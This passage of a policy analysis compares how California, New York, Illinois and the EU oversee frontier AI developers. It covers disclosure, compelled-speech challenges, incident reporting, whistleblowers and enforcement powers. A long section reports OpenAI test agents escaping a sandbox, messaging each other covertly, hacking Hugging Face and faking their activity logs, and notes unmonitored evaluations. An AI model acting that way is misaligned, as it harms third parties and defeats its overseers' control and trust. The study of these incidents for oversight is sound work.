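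The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, presumably counted from publication. That rule doesn't cover test records that were never part of a published document, and SB 53 doesn't generally require developers to keep them. Five years after a release, the state might therefore be able to read the full protocol but find no record of whether the company followed it.

New York's first version of the RAISE Act was much stronger on both points. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required a developer to keep the full protocol, with the dates of every revision, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The developer also had to keep its test results for that period, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. If a developer published a protocol and released a model in January 2027, then withdrew the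 model in January 2030, the original act would have required it to keep the full protocol until January 2035. Under the current rule, it could delete the redacted passages in January 2032.

Under the original act, the Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency services division could also ask for the protocol. The developer could redact only what federal law required, so it could withhold trade secrets from the public but not from the state. The amended act dropped this right of access. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending text, the new AI office may consider requiring developers to send it their protocols, but the clause does not specify whether it could demand unredacted copies. The amended act did add a transparency report for each model, which the original act lacked.

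Illinois law gives the private auditor access to unredacted documents, though the auditor may have to read them on the company's premises without taking notes. The state itself has a right to see only the audit report, subject to the same redactions as the public copy. The Illinois General Assembly nevertheless exempted unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, so it evidently expected officials to obtain some.

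### Full disclosure to the regulator in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice nearly reverses the American arrangement. The AI Office sees the protocol and the Model Reports in full, while the public gets at most summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company can therefore tell the AI Office exactly where its filter fails without informing people who want to bypass it. The company also has less reason to write vaguely, since competitors and campaigners will not see the full documents.

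The drawback is that Europeans have to trust the AI Office. If it accepts a poor justification for releasing a model, nobody outside is likely to find out. In California, a watchdog group can accuse a company of breaking its protocol within days of a release, because the group can read the protocol. The original RAISE Act would have combined the two approaches by giving the public a redacted protocol and the state a nearly complete one. Developers would probably have lost nothing by this except some control over their secrets.

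### What outsiders can check

A reader of two public OpenAI documents, the Preparedness Framework and the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, could follow the company's reasoning from the test scores in the card to the model's High rating for cyber capability, and from that rating to the safeguards listed in the framework.

Critics then compared those safeguards with what the card disclosed about OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff. They based their allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 on that comparison, without using leaked or subpoenaed material.

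But the critics could make it only because OpenAI had been candid. SB 53 requires a summary of the steps a developer took to follow its protocol. OpenAI believed that its protocol did not require the disputed safeguards in this case, so it could have left the subject out. A shorter system card might have met the legal minimum while giving the critics no evidence.

Outside readers could not check other parts of the framework. They could not tell from the two documents whether the person who approved the release had studied the test results or had settled on the launch date first. They also had no way to count the employees using the model, which they needed to do to judge whether its internal use was "large-scale". And they had to take the scores on trust, because the card alone could not rule out earlier runs with less favorable results.

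Outsiders can also test a released model. If a researcher quickly gets past a filter that the company called robust, the company's claim looks doubtful. Checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder, because developers often run those tests on a version that does not refuse requests, and the public version's refusals can hide the ability.

An outsider who finds a likely breach still has to persuade someone else to act. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and New York's act expressly gives private parties no right to sue. Public documents are best for catching a missing report or a published result that conflicts with a published promise. They are poor evidence about meetings, internal access and security, for which the state would need the company's own records.

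### Can a state compel these disclosures?

In the United States, a law that requires a company to publish information regulates its speech, so a developer could challenge these duties under the First Amendment. The obvious precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they moderated state-chosen categories of content, and the owner of X, formerly Twitter, sued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, blocked the requirement. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the judges thought a state might be able to require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies, but objected that this law also made companies take up "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" such as hate speech and misinformation.

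Whether a disclosure law survives a court challenge depends largely on which legal test the court applies. The default for compelled speech is strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws pass. Commercial speech gets an easier test, *Central Hudson*, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, *Zauderer*, covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws judged under *Zauderer* survive.

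California would argue that safety disclosures are facts about a product, such as whether a model broke into a test network, rather than judgments about contested questions such as how to define hate speech. SB 53 also lets a company report that it found no catastrophic risk, whereas the cancer warnings for glyphosate and acrylamide that courts have struck down required businesses to pass on a disputed scientific conclusion.

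The argument is good, but it doesn't cover the whole statute. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and their efforts to reduce them. It held that the law made businesses "opine on and mitigate" those risks, a description that also comes close to fitting SB 53. The state's best reply is that the reports about children required companies to judge which content was harmful, which raised a censorship concern that tests of a model's hacking ability do not.

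In a newer decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (9 November 2026), the Ninth Circuit distinguished facts from judgements when it ruled two to one on California's climate disclosure laws. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy, because these are factual data relevant to investment. It found that the state probably could not require reports on climate-related financial risk, because these called for predictive and subjective judgements. The dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions reports too.

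By that reasoning, test results and the involvement of outside evaluators look like the emissions data. A developer's account of what could make a model catastrophically dangerous looks more like the climate risk report, because it is a prediction based on the state's definition. California could answer that a transparency report only summarises assessments the company has already made under its own protocol. But the state also requires the protocol, so that answer is partly circular.

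If a court did apply strict scrutiny, California could easily show that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but it would have a harder time showing that the law is narrowly tailored. A challenger could cite Europe to argue that confidential reports to a regulator would protect the public while forcing developers to publish less. The state would have to show that the public catches problems a regulator misses, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would be useful evidence.

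Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and to tie them to the products that customers are choosing between. This is sensible legal advice, but it has a drawback for safety, because the most informative thing a developer can write is often its explanation of why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Code of Practice requires that explanation in developers' reports to the AI Office. An American law that made companies publish it would be at greater risk in court than one that required only scores.

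No company appears to have sued to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of early December 2026, though a developer could also raise these arguments as a defence if a state sued it. The closest live case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, challenged the law as compelled speech. It also argued that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to give up trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The Fifth Amendment claim would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

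In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes passages that show he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help the public choose between models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI might still win as the case developed. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026).

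Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could undo other disclosure laws even if the company loses. The state could win, for instance, on the ground that training data matters to customers. That reasoning would help SB 53 less, because most of the people harmed by a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits. Since SB 53 is severable, a court could strike down the requirement to publish risk summaries and keep the duty to follow a protocol, but outsiders would then have much less to compare the protocol with.

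## What information can a regulator obtain?

Suppose a developer's protocol promises that software will monitor everything a new model does on the company's own computers, but engineers turn the monitor off for three weeks because it slows them down. The company's published documents would not show that it had broken its protocol. In California, New York and Illinois, officials would probably find out only if the company or an employee told them, or if the Attorney General already suspected something and demanded records. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, as it can demand the records without waiting for a complaint and, in some circumstances, test the model itself.

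### Routine filings

The filing most likely to mention the monitor is the summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, which a large developer in California normally sends to the Office of Emergency Services every three months. But the text published by the California Legislature requires a summary only of "any assessment" the company has made, and sets no minimum content. A company that assessed nothing would have nothing to send, though it would probably be violating its own protocol, which must describe how it assesses this risk. Even an honest summary would describe the monitor as working if the company finished its assessment a week before the engineers turned the monitor off.

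A Californian developer can change this schedule by notifying the office in writing, but in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree.

California exempts these summaries from public records requests, and its Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know". SB 53 expressly lets the office share incident reports and employees' reports with other state agencies, but that clause does not mention the summaries. It is therefore unclear whether the Attorney General, the only official who can sue, will routinely see them. New York's law, by contrast, lets its AI office share the summaries with other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General.

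From 1 January 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. According to the text from the New York State Senate, the statement lists the company's names and addresses, three people officials can contact, and its main owners. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must name only those who own at least half. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes. Illinois has copied this requirement but requires renewal every year.

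Nothing on that list concerns safety, so the list mainly helps the state identify the companies it regulates and whom to contact. The contact person must receive official inquiries, but the act does not expressly require the company to answer them. The act does require each statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and New York might use that phrase to add questions about monitoring or testing. A company would argue that the list in the statute limits what the office can ask.

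### Critical safety incidents

Developers must report some events without waiting for the next filing. All three states use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident, which protocols must also address. Three parts require actual harm from a catastrophic risk, from loss of control of a model, or from unauthorised access to its weights or their alteration or theft. The fourth, the deception clause, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test of such behaviour and shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

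The company would not have to report the three weeks without a monitor, because people turned the monitor off and nobody got hurt. If the model had disabled the monitor and falsified the logs to hide this, the company might have to report it under the deception clause. But the company itself would first decide whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and would have an incentive to decide that the behaviour did not.

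CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this definition as a high bar, covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already happened. The deception clause makes it slightly broader, but the criticism is sound. In the months before the article appeared in September, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. If a model escapes through a gap in the network settings without deceiving anyone, its developer probably has nothing to report unless the model hurts someone or causes catastrophic damage. Governor Newsom's September order asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

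The states differ in how quickly a developer must report and to whom.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
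| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| State's first yearly report on incidents | Due 1 January 2027 | Due 1 January 2028 | Due 1 January 2029 |

California's 15-day period starts when a developer discovers "the critical safety incident". A company could argue that it had found only a strange pattern in its logs, and didn't discover an incident until its lawyers compared the pattern with the definition. New York and Illinois refer to reasonable belief, which makes that argument harder.

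Developers can send the 24-hour report to the police or another public safety agency, so the AI regulator may hear about the most urgent incidents later than other officials do. The 24-hour deadline also applies only to events that meet the definition of an incident, so it would not cover stolen model weights that the thief has only threatened to use.

A first report can be very short. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. SB 53 does not require the developer to attach logs or explain the cause. If the developer learns more later, it "may" file an amended report, but apparently does not have to. The EU's Code of Practice requires more follow-up. A signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send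 a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also report a theft of model weights within five days, even if nobody has been injured.

California could stop receiving the reports. Its Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, and SB 53 expressly allows the office to choose a federal rule that does not require reports to California. New York has the same option but would require developers to send the state's AI office a copy of each federal report.

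Members of the public can report incidents too, which might help if an outside company finds a model in its systems. Officials must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

No official count of incidents is available yet. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the date for the first report. The Office of Emergency Services must anonymise and aggregate the information, so the report may show how many incidents developers reported without identifying the companies involved.

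### Employees who report concerns

In the example, the people most likely to know about the missing monitor work for the company. California's special protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That would include someone who reviews the monitor's alerts, but probably not an engineer who uses the model to write code. An outside contractor does not appear to be an "employee".

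That engineer still has some protection. SB 53 leaves in place section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees of any company who report suspected violations of the law to the government. Breaking the protocol violates SB 53, so the engineer could report the missing monitor under section 1102.5. A covered employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk when the company has broken no law, which matters most when a protocol is weak. If the company had never promised to monitor the model, the alert reviewer could still warn the Attorney General that the lack of monitoring was dangerous, but the engineer would have much less protection for doing the same.

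The special protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or to California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the company's own incident reports.

If a company punishes a covered employee who made a report, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues and order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

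A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who used it every month on the investigation. It must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. Officers and directors who learn of the missing monitor this way will find it hard to claim later that they did not know. The process also creates records that the Attorney General could demand.

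The employee provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting rule does. Their definition includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage, and they cover models below the compute threshold. An employee may therefore be protected because they work on a kind of incident that the company has no duty to report.

Illinois adopted California's definition of a covered employee and its internal reporting channel, and added the state's emergency management agency to the bodies that can receive protected reports. It did not copy California's rules on proof and legal fees, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law for remedies. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but Section 740 of New York's Labor Law may still protect people who report concerns. It covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors, whether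 they report a suspected breach of law or a substantial danger to public health or safety. In Europe, the AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors.

Employees can reveal facts that no filing is designed to capture, such as a manager's instruction to turn off a monitoring system. But a regulator learns these facts only if an employee notices the problem, understands that it is a breach, and risks a well-paid job to report it. Only a few people on a safety team may know about the problem, in which case the company will soon work out who made an anonymous report.

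### Demanding records and testing models

A regulator that suspects a breach needs the monitor's logs, the messages about turning it off and perhaps access to the model.

| Regulator | Can it demand records? | Can it require access to test a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Not under SB 53 | No |
| California Attorney General | Yes, by subpoena in an investigation | Not under SB 53 |
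| New York's AI office | Not directly, but it can make rules requiring more reports | No |
| New York Attorney General | Yes, by subpoena under general law | Not under the RAISE Act |
| Illinois emergency management agency and Attorney General | Only the redacted audit report under the Illinois Act | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, by formal request | Yes, under certain conditions |

SB 53 does not give anyone a right to inspect a developer, but the Attorney General can demand records under California's Government Code, which lets the heads of state departments investigate possible violations of law and issue subpoenas. The Attorney General does not have to file a lawsuit or prove a breach first. Since 1961, the California Supreme Court has compared this power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion or simply to make sure people are obeying the law. The demand must be relevant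 to the investigation and reasonably specific, and a company can contest it in court.

The Attorney General could already lawfully ask every large developer for its monitoring logs, but a prosecutor's office with many other responsibilities is unlikely to do so without a reason to suspect a particular company. The company also may not have kept the logs, since SB 53 does not generally require it to.

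Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", in which government bodies have the power to check companies' claims. That description is generous, because the statute has detailed rules on what companies must send but leaves checking to an investigative power that predates AI. In the same Carnegie Endowment report, they acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

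New York's Department of Financial Services examines banks and insurers, but the RAISE Act does not give its AI office a similar power to examine developers. The office can, however, adopt rules to implement the act and consider further "reporting or publication requirements", such as requiring information after a critical safety incident. It could probably require a quarterly record of every period in which a promised safeguard was not working. The company would then have to disclose the missing monitor or lie about it. A rule allowing inspectors into the company's offices would be much harder to justify, because an inspection is not a reporting or publication requirement.

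New York's Attorney General can subpoena records when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business. Illinois's Attorney General would have to rely on powers in other laws. Any of the three could also sue and obtain documents through the normal court process, but it would first need enough evidence to start a case.

No state regulator can require a developer to hand over a model for testing. Officials could buy access like any other customer, but they, like outside researchers, could then test only the released version.

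### The AI Office's powers

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already send the AI Office their full protocols and detailed reports on each model, so it starts with more information than any American regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the office has also had formal powers over providers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers in the order the office would normally use them.

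The office can first require a provider to supply documents and information. In the monitor example, it could ask for the logs and an explanation of the three-week gap. Refusal is itself a ground for a fine, as The Next Web points out, so the office would not have to prove that the company had also mishandled a risk. The powers cover any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A company might still dispute a request about a model it uses only internally, because most of the AI Act's duties depend on placing a model on the European market.

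The office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to assess compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office. The provider must give access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include source code, and the office may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Testing could reveal, for example, an ability that the provider's own tests missed. It would be less useful for finding out whether a monitor was running in March, because the office would still depend on the provider's records for that.

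Finally, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. For example, a voluntary promise to keep a monitor running could become an enforceable commitment that the regulator helped write.

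The European Commission appears to have no public record of using any of these formal powers against a developer by early December 2026. It reserves them for cases where its informal compliance dialogues are not enough. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), several groups have pressed for strong enforcement. Neither a dialogue nor an information request has to be public, so the lack of public action is only weak evidence that nothing is happening. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the AI Office has found serious problems and fixed them quietly or has not looked very hard.

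The Commission moved faster under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. As Christoph recounts, it opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, although none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph suggests that the AI Office could start by sending information requests to everyone who signed the Code. This is a good idea because a routine request does not imply wrongdoing and would show whether developers keep the records they would need in an investigation.

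The powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, although the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, delayed other rules. It postponed those for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). As proposed, the package would also have made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms. Christoph warned that such duties would add to the work of an already understaffed office.

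### Staff and expertise

The AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk is small, according to Christoph, and few independent evaluators are qualified to test such models. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even 160 people would have to keep up with new models, checking a long report and a set of tests for each.

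California's agencies are much larger, but mostly do other work. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists 1,914 positions and $3 billion for the Office of Emergency Services in the governor's proposed budget for 2026–27. About $2.4 billion of that is for grants and disaster funding. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would have 6,093 positions and $1.3 billion for everything from criminal appeals to forensic laboratories. Probably only a tiny fraction of either agency's staff works on SB 53.

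The state has some relevant expertise. The Office of Emergency Services oversees California's Cybersecurity Integration Center and now employs Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report. The Department of Justice has a cybercrime section. But working out from a million lines of logs whether a model evaded its monitor takes much more skill than reading a short incident summary, and a developer under investigation will usually have more specialists than the state.

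New York and Illinois charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. This is a better way to fund oversight than California's SB 53, which has no similar charge, because the regulator can hire more staff without competing with schools and hospitals for money. However, neither the New York nor the Illinois act sets a minimum number of staff or requires any of them to have technical training.

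California may soon seek much broader powers. On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations that would have the state set baseline safety standards, widen incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would also let the state order a company to shut down a model immediately in an emergency. Officials would need to understand within hours what a model was doing to use the shutdown power well, but current law gives a developer up to 15 days to send them a short statement about most incidents.

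## What did the Hugging Face incident show about enforcement?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. In November, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under consumer protection and nuisance laws much older than SB 53.

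### From the first warning to the lawsuit

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, two months before the attack. During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate or use the internet, but by 26 May they had found ways to do both. An OpenAI team noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not grasp the significance of what it had seen. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents were online again and had a new message board.

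The test required agents to retrieve a hidden answer by exploiting software flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards because refusals would have prevented it from measuring how well the models could hack. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents searched for answers on other companies' computers and got into Hugging Face's systems using exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws.

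About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The known damage was limited. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July but reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own. OpenAI says that one of its own security alerts led it to the agents on 19 July, and that it linked them to Hugging Face the next day. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed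 it. The two accounts could both be partly true if the alert exposed the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network and Hugging Face supplied the rest.

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

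| | What OpenAI has said | What the state alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | A team saw some in late May, and in hindsight they should have triggered an earlier response | OpenAI ignored or missed them |
| Monitoring | The monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these tests | OpenAI misled the public with assurances of strict control and constant oversight |
| Cause | The agents combined previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that OpenAI had tested | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" and came from a culture that puts growth before safety |
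| Other incidents | OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by November, by the state's count | OpenAI admitted to the state that there had been more than 80 |
| Since the attack | OpenAI has added isolation and monitoring, and paused some training | On 20 September another agent escaped, and its training run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape |

OpenAI's timeline helps the state argue that the incident was foreseeable. By 5 July its agents had reached the internet and taken administrator-level control of an internal service, so the company had reason to expect that they would try again. It was less obvious, but not far-fetched, that they would attack another company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system when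 a researcher challenged it to, and then went further than the researcher had asked.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been killed or injured and no catastrophe had occurred, so only the deception clause in the definition of a critical safety incident could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the attack against that clause in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

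The clause applies only if a model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July the public evidence did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. OpenAI later let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate the agents' behaviour, and they found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion probably doesn't apply here, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking in a sealed environment, not to find out whether agents would falsify records or attack a stranger. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

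Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, that the event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", would be the hardest to meet. The attack caused no physical injury and limited financial loss, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. There is still a reasonable case that it met the condition, because SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and this event was both. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But the clause leaves unclear whether an event that reveals an existing danger, without adding to it, shows an *increased* risk.

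The emergency office gave its answer 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. It seems not to have changed its position afterwards, since a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. An official needs the developer's logs to judge whether a model deceived the developer, and SB 53 gives the office no way to demand them. Arnold and Llerena criticize the definition for the same reason, arguing that a report is meant to produce this information, so the duty to report shouldn't depend on already having it.

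If the attack qualified, the 15-day reporting period began when OpenAI discovered the incident. By OpenAI's account, that was 19 or 20 July, so the report would have been due on 3 or 4 August. The state could argue for an earlier date, because a team had seen agents on the internet in May. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, in more detail than the state's form requires, so the lack of a mandatory report did little harm in this instance. The lack of one matters more for the incidents OpenAI did not announce. If the state's figures are right, there were more than 50 of those by November, and few are likely to have met the definition either.

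The five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches in the EU's Code of Practice might have applied, but OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover a research model the company never put on the market.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. The bill's reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of serious harm, which OpenAI could have disputed, but the state would not have needed to show deception.

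### What had OpenAI promised about internal testing?

A large developer that breaks its own protocol violates SB 53 whether or not the event is reportable. OpenAI announced its current protocol, the Frontier Governance Framework, two days after its agents first reached the internet. The framework therefore applied to the July attack, though perhaps not to the first escapes. OpenAI commits in it only to "appropriate" mitigations, so to prove a violation, the state would have to show that the safeguards around this test were inappropriate.

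Its best evidence would be the monitors. OpenAI says that before the attack it was already using software to read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not during these evaluations. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That finding somewhat overstates how well the earlier monitors would have worked, since OpenAI had improved them with hindsight. Still, the company's reason for reducing safeguards doesn't apply to monitoring. Refusals would have spoiled the measurement of hacking ability, but it is hard to see how monitoring would have.

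OpenAI's experts would answer that the company relied on isolation, had tested the sandbox, and could not have defended against flaws nobody had found. Their case would be harder to make than in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where critics could point only to a missing safeguard. OpenAI has admitted that the safeguard missing this time would probably have caught the attack.

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) promised a review under its older policy, the Preparedness Framework. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute centred on that policy's promise of misalignment safeguards. OpenAI argued then that the model lacked long-range autonomy, a defence it would struggle to repeat after this attack. But the promise of safeguards covers "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment. It could also argue that SB 53 no longer holds it to the Preparedness Framework, if it ever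 did.

### Why sue under older laws?

The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the wording of an SB 53 violation, but presents that failure as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

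The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Its "unlawful" part covers violations of other laws, so a company that breaks almost any statute in the course of business also breaks this one. A breach of SB 53 or unauthorised access to other organisations' computers could support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The state can therefore use a protocol in such a case without bringing a separate claim under SB 53. The earlier *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* says that lawmakers intentionally used "broad, sweeping language" to cover both new and familiar forms of misconduct.

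The "fraudulent" part is probably more useful here. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive. SB 53's rule on false statements is narrower because it has a good-faith exception and focuses on catastrophic risk and the protocol. If OpenAI assured customers that it tested dangerous models in secure, constantly monitored sandboxes, the state can argue that this was misleading without first proving that the sandbox was related to catastrophic risk.

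A public nuisance is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe tests are not valuable enough to society to justify the danger they pose to companies, public bodies and people online, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This is the riskier claim, because most Californians noticed nothing in July. The state will have to rely on the risk of further escapes to show a danger to the public, so the other incidents matter. Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as "one of 80 known incidents", but that figure counts occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during tests, not attacks on outsiders.

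SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaching a protocol, but the older laws also allow court orders. The California Attorney General's *People v. Hyundai* explains that under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can ask a judge to stop any person who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The penalty per violation under the Unfair Competition Law is much smaller, at $2,500 for each defendant compared with up to $1 million under SB 53.

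An order to test models "safely" would have the same defect as the order in the LabMD case, since a judge could not tell what it required. OpenAI may have solved this problem for the state by adopting more specific rules. Since the attack, it has required its monitors to run on all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A court could make both rules binding, and either side could use the logs to check compliance.

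The state alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the run went on for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is true and the alert was among the most severe, OpenAI missed its own 30-minute standard less than four weeks after announcing it. The lapse would not break SB 53 unless the rule was also in OpenAI's protocol, but the state could use it to argue that the company's assurances are still unreliable.

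OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. Those incidents would not excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI, though they may help the company show that its precautions were normal for the industry. A competitor that published less would have been harder to sue, because several of the state's allegations closely follow facts that OpenAI published about itself. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that voluntary reporting exposes open companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones.

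### What did the subpoena produce?

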